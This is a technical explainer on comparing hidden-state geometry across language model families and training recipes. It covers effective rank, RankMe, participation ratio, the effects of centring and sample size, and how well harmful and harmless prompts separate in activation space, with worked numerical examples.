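# Comparing the geometry of internal representations across language model families and training recipes

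## Hidden states, prompt sets and training recipes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, or activations. A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a few hundred prompts produce a cloud of points. The cloud may spread over many dimensions or mostly along a few, and the points for harmful requests may be well separated from the points for harmless ones or mixed in among them. Researchers measure these geometric properties to compare models from different developers, and models that one developer trained in different ways.

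Much of the interest comes from safety. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the standard test is to send a model some of these requests and count the refusals. This doesn't show whether the model would still refuse if the prompt were reworded or the model were trained further. *SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) calls susceptibility to such changes "alignment fragility" and points out that testers usually discover it only after making the change. Researchers hope to use the geometry of the unmodified model to see how training built the refusal, and from that to predict how durable it is.

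There is some evidence that a model's internals hold information that its refusals do not. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified individual weights that support harmful answers, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, and set them to zero. Harmful answers dropped sharply while most general abilities held up, and this separation was much cleaner in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions. So safety training had reorganised the weights, even in models whose refusals remain easy to get around. This result doesn't show whether the shape of a cloud of hidden states carries similar information, which is hard to determine because two clouds can differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

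### From a prompt to a matrix

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabulary size varies widely between models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 128,000 entries for Llama 3.1, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2024) reports 151,643 for Qwen 2.5. *Gemma 2* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports about 256,000, and Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* lists 32,768. The same sentence can therefore become a different number of tokens in each model.

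The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to each token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, and Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers. Layer 20 is therefore 71% of the way up the Qwen model and 48% of the way up the Gemma model, so comparisons across families often use relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

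A prompt of 20 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers. Most of the studies here keep only the vectors at the prompt's last token. In these models, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. At the final layer, its vector also determines the probabilities for the next token (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*). If the model refuses, it draws the first word of the refusal from these probabilities.

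All the geometric analysis starts from matrices built by running N prompts and stacking the N last-token vectors from one layer as rows. Each matrix has N rows and d columns, where d is the length of each vector. Lee and colleagues use 1,000 prompts, so for Llama 3.1 8B they get a 1,000 by 4,096 matrix at each of 32 layers.

### The shape of a cloud

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose four prompts give the hidden states (13, 5), (7, −1), (11, 1) and (9, 3). Their mean is (10, 2), the centre of the cloud. Subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Call the matrix of these centred rows X. The covariance matrix is then

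$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The two 5s are the variances of the two coordinates, the average squared distance of each from its mean. The 4 is their covariance, which is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The coordinates are equally spread, but a plot of the points shows a cloud stretched along the diagonal.

We can describe the stretch by measuring variance along different directions. A direction is a vector of length 1, and the projection of a point onto it is how far the point lies along that direction. We compute it by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. Along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), the four projections are 4.24, −4.24, 0 and 0, with a variance of 9. Along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), they are 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41, with a variance of 1. No direction has more variance than the first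 or less than the second. These two directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and 9 and 1 are its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to 10, as do the variances of the two original coordinates, 5 and 5, but 90% of the total now lies along one direction.

The covariance matrix of 4,096-dimensional hidden states has 4,096 eigenvalues. The more steeply they fall from largest to smallest, the fewer directions hold most of the variance. Effective rank and similar measures summarize the eigenvalues in one number. The number of prompts limits how high that number can be, since 1,000 points, once centred, can have at most 999 eigenvalues above zero however wide the model is.

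None of this uses labels. Suppose that (13, 5) and (11, 1) came from harmful requests and the other two points from harmless ones. The group means are (12, 3) and (8, 1), and the line between them runs about 18 degrees off the long diagonal. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts can therefore differ from the direction of greatest spread. Studies of refusal use both kinds of direction, and "the safety direction" in a paper may refer to either. Separation, the other main measure, compares the two groups' projections on whichever direction the researchers chose.

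### What goes into the prompt set

The cloud depends on the prompts, and "harmful versus harmless" can mean more than one thing. Lee and colleagues draw 500 harmful requests from three safety collections (AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails) and 500 harmless instructions from two general ones (Alpaca and OASST). They match the two halves by token count so that length does not separate them. Their labels describe the request, so all 500 points from harmful requests would be labelled harmful even if the model answered every request.

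Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, label the response rather than the request. They asked each model questions from a set of 7,745 potentially harmful or unethical ones, had other language models judge the answers, and looked for internal features that predict a harmful answer. Differences found this way relate to what the model does, whereas differences between types of request might reflect only topic or phrasing. Li and colleagues run ordinary, unlabeled web text through the models because they are interested in how many dimensions the hidden states occupy in general.

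Prompt formatting also matters because chat models use a template, a set of special markers showing whose turn it is. With the template on, the last token may be one of those markers instead of the user's final word. Lee and colleagues measured some models with raw prompts and some with templates, and compare scores only within one protocol.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5. The two smaller Gemma 2 models instead learned to match the full set of next-token probabilities from a larger "teacher" model, a method called distillation. Safety filtering also starts at this stage. Meta removed websites likely to contain unsafe content, and Google DeepMind filtered its pretraining data to make harmful output less likely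 even before fine-tuning. Pretraining produces the base checkpoint, where a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights.

Everything after that is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to make those responses more probable. In safety training, the good response to a harmful request is normally a refusal.

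The next stage works from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. *Llama 2* (2023) sets out the classic order: pretraining, SFT, then RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Given a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, it minimises

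$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π_θ is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, typically the model after SFT. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set before training. The loss falls as the ratio π_θ/π_ref for the preferred response grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected response. Safety data can easily use the same format, with a refusal as the preferred response and a compliant answer as the rejected one.

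In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model earns a reward when a program verifies its answer, for example by checking the solution to a mathematics problem or running tests on code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced RLVR as a final stage in *Tulu 3* (2024). RLVR is the training stage least likely to contain safety data, since no simple program can check whether a refusal was appropriate. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists RLVR datasets for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which cover mathematics and instruction-following constraints.

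### What the developers have published

Six training recipes come up often in this literature. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that Ai2 modelled OLMo 2's post-training on Tulu 3, which Ai2 also developed.

| Model | Post-training, in order | Checkpoints released |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Six rounds of SFT and DPO, with model averaging | Base and final |
| Qwen 2.5 | SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning with a reward model | Base and final |
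| Gemma 2 | SFT, RLHF, then model averaging | Base and final |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Instruction tuning, recipe unpublished | Base and final |
| Tulu 3 8B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Every stage, starting from the Llama 3.1 8B base |
| OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Every stage, plus thousands from earlier in training |

Meta describes its safety work in the most detail. Its SFT data mixes adversarial prompts with borderline ones, which are harmless requests that look dangerous, to keep the model from learning to refuse too much. Its DPO data also includes both kinds. Meta found that the safety pairs worked best when the two responses were nearly at right angles in an embedding space, so a geometric criterion shaped the data. It also found that the 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to reach similar safety, and it adjusted the mix by size. Llama models of different sizes therefore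 have slightly different recipes. Gemma recipes also differ by size, since Google DeepMind distilled the 2B and 9B versions and trained the 27B from scratch.

Alibaba documents safety training for Qwen 2.5 only in the last stage of post-training, where harmlessness is one of six criteria for labelling the reward model's data. Its description of the more than one million SFT examples lists mathematics, coding, logic and several other skills but not safety, which the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) did list for the previous generation. The roughly 150,000 DPO pairs cover tasks with checkable answers. The SFT set probably contains some refusals, but outsiders cannot check. Orgad and colleagues found that pretrained Qwen models already refuse some harmful requests, and they suspect that these models received at least partial alignment training. The refusals may also come from the synthetic pretraining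 text, some of which Alibaba generated with an earlier chat model. Either way, a Qwen base model is a poor substitute for a model with no safety training.

Mistral 7B v0.3 is nearly the opposite case. Mistral AI calls the chat version a quick demonstration and warns that it "does not have any moderation mechanisms". NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3* adds only that the fine-tuning used publicly available conversation datasets, which matches Mistral AI's description of the original release in *Mistral 7B* (2023). The model is therefore a useful but imperfect contrast, because public conversation data may well contain refusals that another chatbot wrote.

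The short labels in comparison papers leave out much of this detail. Upadhyaya and Sikdar list Llama 3.1 as trained with SFT and RLHF, but Meta tried that style of reinforcement learning and chose DPO instead, which needed less computation and performed better. Lee and colleagues say that their training labels describe checkpoints and are not controlled comparisons of methods.

Ai2 released the data and code for Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 along with the weights, so anyone can count the safety examples at each training stage, measure the model before and after it, or rerun the stage with one thing changed. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* took the last approach with OLMo 2 1B, putting a treated model and a control through identical post-training. Tulu 3 8B also shares a base model with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so researchers can compare two recipes applied to the same starting point.

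A few other lineages can also be compared step by step. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists Zephyr, which outside developers built from the first Mistral 7B with separate SFT and DPO checkpoints. *Coopshift* (2026) assembles seven lineages, each with a base model, an SFT model and a preference- or reward-trained model. Its notes on InternLM2 show that checkpoints are easy to mismatch, because the developer released two pretrained 7B models and only one is the parent of the SFT version. OLMo 3 offers the most to compare. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), three lines of post-training start from its 7B base, one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning without SFT.

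## Effective rank and related measures of dimension

Rank is linear algebra's count of dimensions. For a covariance matrix, it is the number of eigenvalues above zero. The small cloud above, with variances of 9 and 1 along its two main directions, has rank 2, and it would still have rank 2 if the variances were 9 and 0.0001. Real hidden states nearly always have a little variance in every available direction, so their rank is usually the maximum, whichever model produced them.

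Researchers therefore use graded counts, in which a direction with little variance adds little to the total. The literature contains at least six such counts. They can differ by a factor of a hundred on the same data, and papers often use the same name for two of them.

### A fractional count of dimensions

The most common measure comes from signal processing, where engineers sometimes have to adjust a parameter until a matrix loses rank. Rank jumps from one whole number to the next, so the usual methods of minimising a smooth function don't work on it. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a smooth substitute. It starts from the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. Dividing each by their sum gives a list of shares, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy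 of those shares:

$$\operatorname{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Entropy measures how even the shares are. It is 0 when one share is 100% and ln n when there are n equal shares. Taking the exponential converts it to a count, so n equal shares give exactly n. Roy and Vetterli proved that the result lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. Multiplying the matrix by a constant or rotating it does not change the result.

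The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Applying the formula to that matrix gives the covariance effective rank:

$$r_{\mathrm{cov}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big),\qquad q_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

Suppose a cloud has covariance eigenvalues 16, 4, 4 and 1. Their shares of the total are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, the entropy of these shares is 1.0008, and the covariance effective rank is 2.72. Apart from a scale factor, these are the eigenvalues in Roy and Vetterli's example of four variables in a ring, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.36 between opposites. The effective rank would be 4 with no correlation and 1.49 with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. The ordinary rank stays at 4 for any correlation below 1.

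Roy and Vetterli justify a fractional value such as 2.72 dimensions with a 1960 theorem by L. L. Campbell. If we draw R independent points from the cloud and form every product that takes one coordinate from each point, the products form a vector in a space of 4^R dimensions. When R is large, about 2.72^R of those dimensions are enough to reproduce the products with negligible error. On average, each draw therefore multiplies the number of significant dimensions by 2.72, rather than by 4.

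*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial by a psychologist, describes effective dimensionality more simply, as the number of independent, equally spread dimensions that would be equivalent to the cloud. Del Giudice warns against reading this number as a shape, since a three-dimensional ellipsoid can have an effective dimensionality of exactly 2 without being flat. Intrinsic dimensionality is a separate quantity, the minimum number of coordinates needed to locate the points. For example, a two-dimensional cloud with variances of 9 and 1 has an intrinsic dimensionality of 2 and a covariance effective rank of 1.38. Random noise also counts towards effective dimensionality, because it weakens the correlations between coordinates.

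### RankMe and the missing square

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, applied Roy and Vetterli's formula to a different matrix. They work on computer vision, and they stacked the vectors that a network produces for N images into a data matrix Z, with one row per image. RankMe uses the singular values of Z itself:

$$\mathrm{RankMe}(Z)=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k(Z)}{\sum_j\sigma_j(Z)}+10^{-7}$$

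The tiny constant only prevents the computer from taking the logarithm of zero. The original definition does not subtract the mean of the rows. Suppose for now that someone has subtracted it, which gives the centred version of RankMe. The covariance eigenvalues are then the squared singular values divided by N:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{\sigma_k(Z)^2}{N}$$

The singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so the example's eigenvalues of 16, 4, 4 and 1 give singular values proportional to 4, 2, 2 and 1. These make up 44%, 22%, 22% and 11% of their sum, which gives a centred RankMe of 3.57, compared with a covariance effective rank of 2.72 for the same cloud.

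Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so it exaggerates differences between directions. A direction with 4 times the singular value of another has 16 times the variance, and one with 40 times the singular value has 1,600 times the variance. If the largest variance in the example rises from 16 to 1,600, that direction holds 99.4% of the variance but only 89% of the sum of singular values. The covariance effective rank drops to 1.04 and centred RankMe to 1.59, where the minimum for both is 1.

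The gap between covariance effective rank and centred RankMe is much larger with a thousand directions. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) reports both measures for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model whose hidden states have 1,024 coordinates. At the middle layer, a single direction holds 99.5% of the variance because of a few extremely large values known as massive activations. Covariance effective rank at that layer is 1.06, and centred RankMe is 121.

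A rough calculation shows how both numbers can be right. If the other 1,023 directions split the remaining 0.5% of the variance equally, they make up 69% of the sum of singular values, because taking square roots makes the small variances larger relative to the big one. The two formulas then give 1.07 and 227. Wang's RankMe is lower than 227 because the real eigenvalues are less even.

So the choice of measure depends on the question. The covariance effective rank describes how the variance is distributed across directions. At this layer it is already near its minimum, so it is useless for detecting further concentration, and RankMe would be the better choice. But RankMe would barely show that one direction accounts for nearly all the variance.

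### Four more summaries of the same eigenvalues

The participation ratio divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this measure equals n. *Latent Object Permanence* (Alpay and Kilictas, 2026) gives its bounds, which are again 1 and the ordinary rank. In the example, the measure is 625/289, or 2.16. Small eigenvalues affect it even less than they affect the covariance effective rank, because squaring shrinks them relative to the large ones.

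The stable rank goes further and compares the total with the largest value alone:

$$\mathrm{srank}(Z)=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

For centred data, the stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, so the example gives 25/16, or 1.56. *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) reports the stable rank alongside a rank based on the entropy of the singular values for two small text encoders. On one set of film-review sentences, one encoder had an entropy-based rank of 384 and a stable rank of 7. The stable rank does not depend on how many directions share the variance that lies outside the largest one.

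The 95%-variance rank is the smallest number of directions that together account for at least 95% of the variance. In the example, the two largest eigenvalues account for 80% and the three largest for 96%, so the rank is 3. This measure is easy to explain, but an 80% cut-off would have given 2, and there is no basis in the data for choosing one cut-off over the other. Del Giudice describes such rules as often arbitrary.

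Finally, some researchers fit a curve to the eigenvalues instead of counting dimensions. If the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), a plot of its logarithm against log i is a straight line with slope −α. The exponent α is 0 when all eigenvalues are equal and has no upper limit. A larger α means faster decay and fewer dimensions in use, so it moves in the opposite direction from the other measures. Li and colleagues call this exponent α-ReQ and found that the hidden states of language models have roughly this kind of spectrum. A least-squares line through the four example eigenvalues gives α = 1.77, though a real estimate would use more than four eigenvalues.

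α is attractive because it does not depend on a model's width, whereas effective rank does. An exact power law with α = 1 gives a covariance effective rank of 182 for 1,024 eigenvalues and 431 for 4,096. But α requires the eigenvalues to follow a power law. Garrido and colleagues found that the eigenvalues did so in healthy image networks, but not in networks whose vectors had collapsed onto a few directions, which are the networks a researcher most wants to detect. In one test, they used each measure to choose a learning rate. The network chosen using α-ReQ reached 36.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, and the one chosen using RankMe reached 59.7%.

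| Measure | Minimum | Maximum | Eigenvalues 16, 4, 4, 1 | Eigenvalues 1,600, 4, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe, centred | 1 | Ordinary rank | 3.57 | 1.59 |
| Covariance effective rank | 1 | Ordinary rank | 2.72 | 1.04 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | Ordinary rank | 2.16 | 1.01 |
| Stable rank | 1 | Ordinary rank | 1.56 | 1.01 |
| 95%-variance rank | 1 | 95% of the ordinary rank, rounded up | 3 | 1 |
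| Power-law exponent | 0 | None | 1.77 | 5.15 |

For any one centred matrix, RankMe is at least as large as the covariance effective rank, which is at least as large as the participation ratio, which is at least as large as the stable rank. If a paper's numbers break this order, the researchers prepared the matrices differently. The 95%-variance rank has no fixed place in this order. In Wang's normally fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-0.6B, the last layer had a centred RankMe of 813, a 95%-variance rank of 690 and a covariance effective rank of 175, all out of 1,024. Depending on the measure, someone could cite the same run to say that the model uses 175 dimensions or 813.

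Variance is also a poor guide to how many dimensions a model needs, so none of these measures should be read as that number. Li and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which answers 97.0% of a set of science questions correctly. When they removed the ten highest-variance directions from its representations, accuracy fell only to 96.6%. When they instead kept only those ten directions, it fell to 15.5%, and even with the top fifty it was only 30.8%. The model evidently relies heavily on directions that contribute almost nothing to a participation ratio or a stable rank.

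### What centring changes

A cloud of hidden states usually lies far from the origin. The covariance matrix describes spread around the cloud's mean m, so the position of the cloud does not affect it. If nobody subtracts the mean, the matrix behind the singular values has an extra term:

$$\frac{1}{N}Z^{\top}Z=\Sigma+m\,m^{\top}$$

The four prompts from the earlier two-dimensional example had a mean of (10, 2) and covariance eigenvalues of 9 and 1. Adding the extra term changes the eigenvalues to 110.7 and 3.3, and RankMe falls from 1.75 to 1.52. The direction with the largest eigenvalue now points almost exactly from the origin towards the cloud's centre, so it mostly reflects where the cloud is and only slightly how it is stretched.

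Centring has a modest effect on RankMe in Wang's unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, raising it from 771 to 823 at the last layer and from 120 to 121 at the middle layer. It is a bigger concern when measuring changes over time. Wang damaged three copies of the model by fine-tuning them at fifteen times the normal learning rate. Centred RankMe fell in all three, by 4.7, 6.7 and 16.4. Uncentred RankMe rose in two of them, by 14.4 and 10.5, and fell by 1.5 in the third. A researcher could therefore report that this kind of damage lowers the rank or that it usually raises it, depending on whether they centred the representations, which papers rarely mention.

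A shrinking mean is the likely explanation. Wang also tracked the average cosine similarity between token vectors scaled to the same length, which is almost exactly the mean's share of their total squared length. It was 39% in the normally trained models and fell under the high learning rate. A smaller mean makes the uncentred singular values more even, which can outweigh a narrowing of the cloud itself.

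Researchers sometimes also standardise the coordinates, dividing each by its own standard deviation, which can matter even more. Two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 99 and 1 have a covariance effective rank of 1.06. After standardising, both variances are 1 and the effective rank is 2. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a study of video and multimodal models, standardises and centres the data for the covariance effective rank but computes RankMe from the raw matrix, so its two measures differ in three ways. Wang does not standardise coordinates, arguing that their unequal variances are part of the signal, but scales each token's vector to a common length. This scaling alone raised the covariance effective rank at the middle layer from 1.06 to 309, while at the last layer it stayed near 192.

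### Why the number of samples caps the result

Every count of dimensions in the table above is at most N − 1 for N centred points, or N without centring.

The number of samples matters well below that ceiling too. Imagine a perfectly round cloud in 4,096 dimensions, with equal variance in every direction, so that its true participation ratio is 4,096. In a finite sample, some directions will show more variance than others by chance, and the eigenvalues will look unequal. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Alpay and Kilictas use as a baseline for unstructured data, describes how unequal. It implies that a sample of N points in d dimensions will have a participation ratio of about

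$$\mathrm{PR}\approx\frac{Nd}{N+d}$$

If the hidden states varied equally in every direction, the estimated effective rank would be 804 with 1,000 prompts, 2,906 with 10,000, and still only 3,935 with 100,000. Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, and a steep spectrum needs fewer samples, so the estimate normally falls short of the true value by much less. But the size of the shortfall depends on the spectrum being studied, so no simple correction factor exists.

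For image vectors with 2,048 coordinates, Garrido and colleagues needed up to 10,000 images to get within 5% of the final RankMe, and they used 25,600 to be safe. Prompt sets in safety research are far smaller. The 1,000 prompts that Lee and colleagues used are enough to compare two models fairly if both are given the same prompts, but not to estimate how many dimensions either model would occupy on unlimited text.

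Using every token instead of only the last one gives more rows. Wang got about 31,000 rows from 256 text sequences this way. These rows are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and they are distributed differently from the last-token vectors of 31,000 prompts. When Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues plot the covariance effective rank, they divide it by its maximum, the smaller of d and N − 1. This puts different models on the same scale, but a small sample still biases the result.

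### From image networks to language models

Researchers brought these measures into machine learning with the assumption that higher values are better. In self-supervised vision, a network trains without labels, typically by learning to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same image. A common failure is dimensional collapse, in which the vectors spread over only a few of the available dimensions. Researchers can't reliably detect it from the training loss, and they normally found it by testing the network on labelled images.

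Garrido and colleagues wanted a warning sign that needed no labels. They trained 110 networks with five methods and compared RankMe with the accuracy of simple classifiers built on the networks' vectors. Within a method, higher RankMe generally went with higher accuracy. One theoretical reason to expect this is that the rank of a linear classifier's inputs limits how well it can fit its training data. When the team chose training settings by highest RankMe alone, ImageNet accuracy was on average less than half a percentage point lower than when they chose using the labels.

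The RankMe paper gives two cautions that later work has not always followed. First, a high rank was necessary for good performance but did not guarantee it. On a dataset of car models, for example, the best network did not have the highest rank. Second, the paper advises comparing rank only between runs of the same method, because other things also affect performance. Using RankMe to rank Llama against Qwen goes against this second caution.

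Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-eRank*, scored a language model by how far its effective rank fell below that of an untrained copy. Contrary to the interpretation above, they treated a larger drop as better, interpreting it as the removal of redundant information, or "noise reduction". They ran a sentence through both models, took the final vector of every token, subtracted the sentence's mean and scaled each result to length 1. They then computed the covariance effective rank of each model's vectors and subtracted the trained value from the untrained one. For a whole dataset, they averaged the entropies over sentences before taking the exponential.

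They tested this on five OPT models, a family from Meta, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the drop grew steadily with model size from 4.6 to 7.3, while accuracy rose from 61.9% to 76.7%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the drop grew less smoothly, from 1.4 to 3.0, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model had a slightly smaller drop and slightly lower accuracy than the 2.7-billion one. This is fairly weak evidence that the score measures quality, because almost anything that increases with model size would correlate with accuracy across five models of one family. The scores are small because each covariance matrix comes from a single sentence, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens minus one.

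The two readings do not strictly contradict each other. Garrido and colleagues compared trained networks with one another, while Wei and colleagues compared a trained network with a random one, whose vectors are spread out because they have no learned structure. A useful network's rank could easily fall between those of a random network and a collapsed one. Still, nobody can know in advance whether a better network will have higher or lower rank, particularly since Wang found a type of damaged language model whose rank was well above that of healthy ones.

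### What to check before comparing two numbers

Del Giudice complained in 2020 that the literature on effective dimensionality was "marred by confusing terminology", and work on language models has added to the confusion. Li and colleagues define "RankMe" as the exponential of the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is the covariance effective rank. They would therefore report 2.72 for the four-eigenvalue example, where centred RankMe is 3.57. Conversely, Boukhari uses "effective rank" for the singular-value entropy of the data matrix, which is RankMe without the tiny constant. Other papers compute the effective rank of a model's weight matrices, or of the change that fine-tuning makes to them, which describes the parameters and involves no prompts.

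Part of the trouble is that Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank for any matrix, so all of these authors can fairly cite them. The name settles very little, and a reader has to look at the formula and the code. The main things to check are:

- which matrix the researchers used (hidden states, weights or a weight update) and, for hidden states, which layer and which tokens
- whether the shares come from singular values or from covariance eigenvalues
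- whether the researchers subtracted the mean, standardised the coordinates or rescaled each vector
- how many rows the matrix had, whether they were prompts or tokens, and whether both models processed the same text
- how wide each model is

If the answers differ, one number usually can't be converted into the other. Two point clouds can have the same covariance effective rank but very different values of RankMe, because each formula reduces the list of eigenvalues to a single number in a different way. If both papers publish the full list of eigenvalues for centred data, anyone can recompute every measure in the table above and resolve at least the differences in formula.

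## Separation between harmful and harmless requests

Unlike effective rank, separation depends on which prompts are harmful. It is the distance between the average representations of harmful and harmless prompts along one direction, measured in within-group standard deviations. Statisticians call it Cohen's d, and some papers write it as a number of σ.

### The computation

Researchers choose a direction and project each prompt's hidden state onto it, usually the last token's at some layer, which reduces every prompt to a single number. If the harmful projections have mean μ₊ and standard deviation s₊, and the harmless ones μ₋ and s₋, then for groups of equal size

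$$\text{separation}=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{s_{\text{pooled}}},\qquad s_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{\frac{s_+^2+s_-^2}{2}}$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful prompts were (13, 5) and (11, 1) and the harmless ones were (7, −1) and (9, 3). The group means differ by (4, 2), which becomes (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1. Along that direction, the harmful prompts fall at 13.9 and 10.3 and the harmless ones at 5.8 and 9.4. The means are 4.47 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1.79, so the separation is 4.47 / 1.79 = 2.5.

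This direction, the difference of means, is the most common choice. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) uses it to check whether someone has altered a model's safety training. The difference of means requires labels. The first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variance, can be found without them, but it may have little to do with harm. It gives a separation of 2.0 in the example but can do much worse in real models. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that in twelve models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, the difference of means lay about 82 degrees from the first principal component of the harmless prompts, nearly a right angle.

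Lee and colleagues compare the chat model with its base checkpoint instead. Their method, contrastive principal component analysis, looks for the direction v of length 1 that maximises

$$v^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{chat}}\,v-\alpha\,v^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{base}}\,v$$

The score of a direction v is the chat model's variance along v minus α times the base model's. The researchers set α to 100, which heavily penalises variance in the base model. A direction with a variance of 5 in the chat model and 0.01 in the base model scores 4, while one with variances of 50 and 1 scores −50. The method therefore favours directions with little variance in the base model. If post-training pushed harmful and harmless prompts apart, the gap adds variance along the line between them, which makes that line a good candidate, but any other new source of variation is also a candidate. The method uses labels only to choose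 α, which the researchers picked from eight values by how well a classifier could then tell the two groups apart.

Searching directly for the direction with the largest separation gives (0.89, −0.45) in the example. Both harmful prompts project to 9.4 and both harmless ones to 6.7, so the spread within each group is zero and the separation is infinite. This happens here only because the example uses tidy numbers. But when hidden states have more coordinates than there are prompts, a direction with infinite separation nearly always exists, even if the labels were assigned at random. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, a perfect score on the prompts used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests.

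### Probes and permutation tests

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers report its accuracy on prompts left out of its training. If harmful and harmless prompts form equal bell curves along a direction, the best threshold classifies 84% of prompts correctly at a separation of 2 standard deviations, 97.7% at 4 and 99.9% at 6. Accuracy is so close to 100% at 6 that it can't be used to tell a separation of 6 from one of 12.

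A probe can combine small differences spread over many coordinates, which a direction chosen in advance may miss, so the two measures can rank models differently. Among the four main models of Lee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B has the largest separation on held-out prompts (3.23, against 2.97 for Qwen 2.5 7B), but Qwen has the highest probe accuracy (95.9%, against 93.7% for Llama).

Many papers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, instead of accuracy. AUROC saturates even sooner than accuracy. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a direction, with average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975. The difference was much larger when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, where the directions caught 79.7% and 70.6% of harmful prompts. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters,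 had an AUROC of 0.939 and caught 30% at the same false-positive rate. If the harmful and harmless scores were normally distributed with equal standard deviations, that AUROC would put their means 2.2 standard deviations apart, and the classifier would catch 44%. The shortfall comes from the shape of the tails, which separation also doesn't capture because it depends only on means and standard deviations.

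Lee and colleagues also ran a permutation test called PERMANOVA, which needs no direction. For N prompts split equally between the groups, its statistic is

$$F=\frac{N\,\lVert m_+-m_-\rVert^2}{4V}$$

where m₊ and m₋ are the group means in the full space and V is the total variance within the groups, added up over all coordinates. The researchers computed F, shuffled the labels 1,000 times, and counted how often shuffled labels gave a value as large as the real ones.

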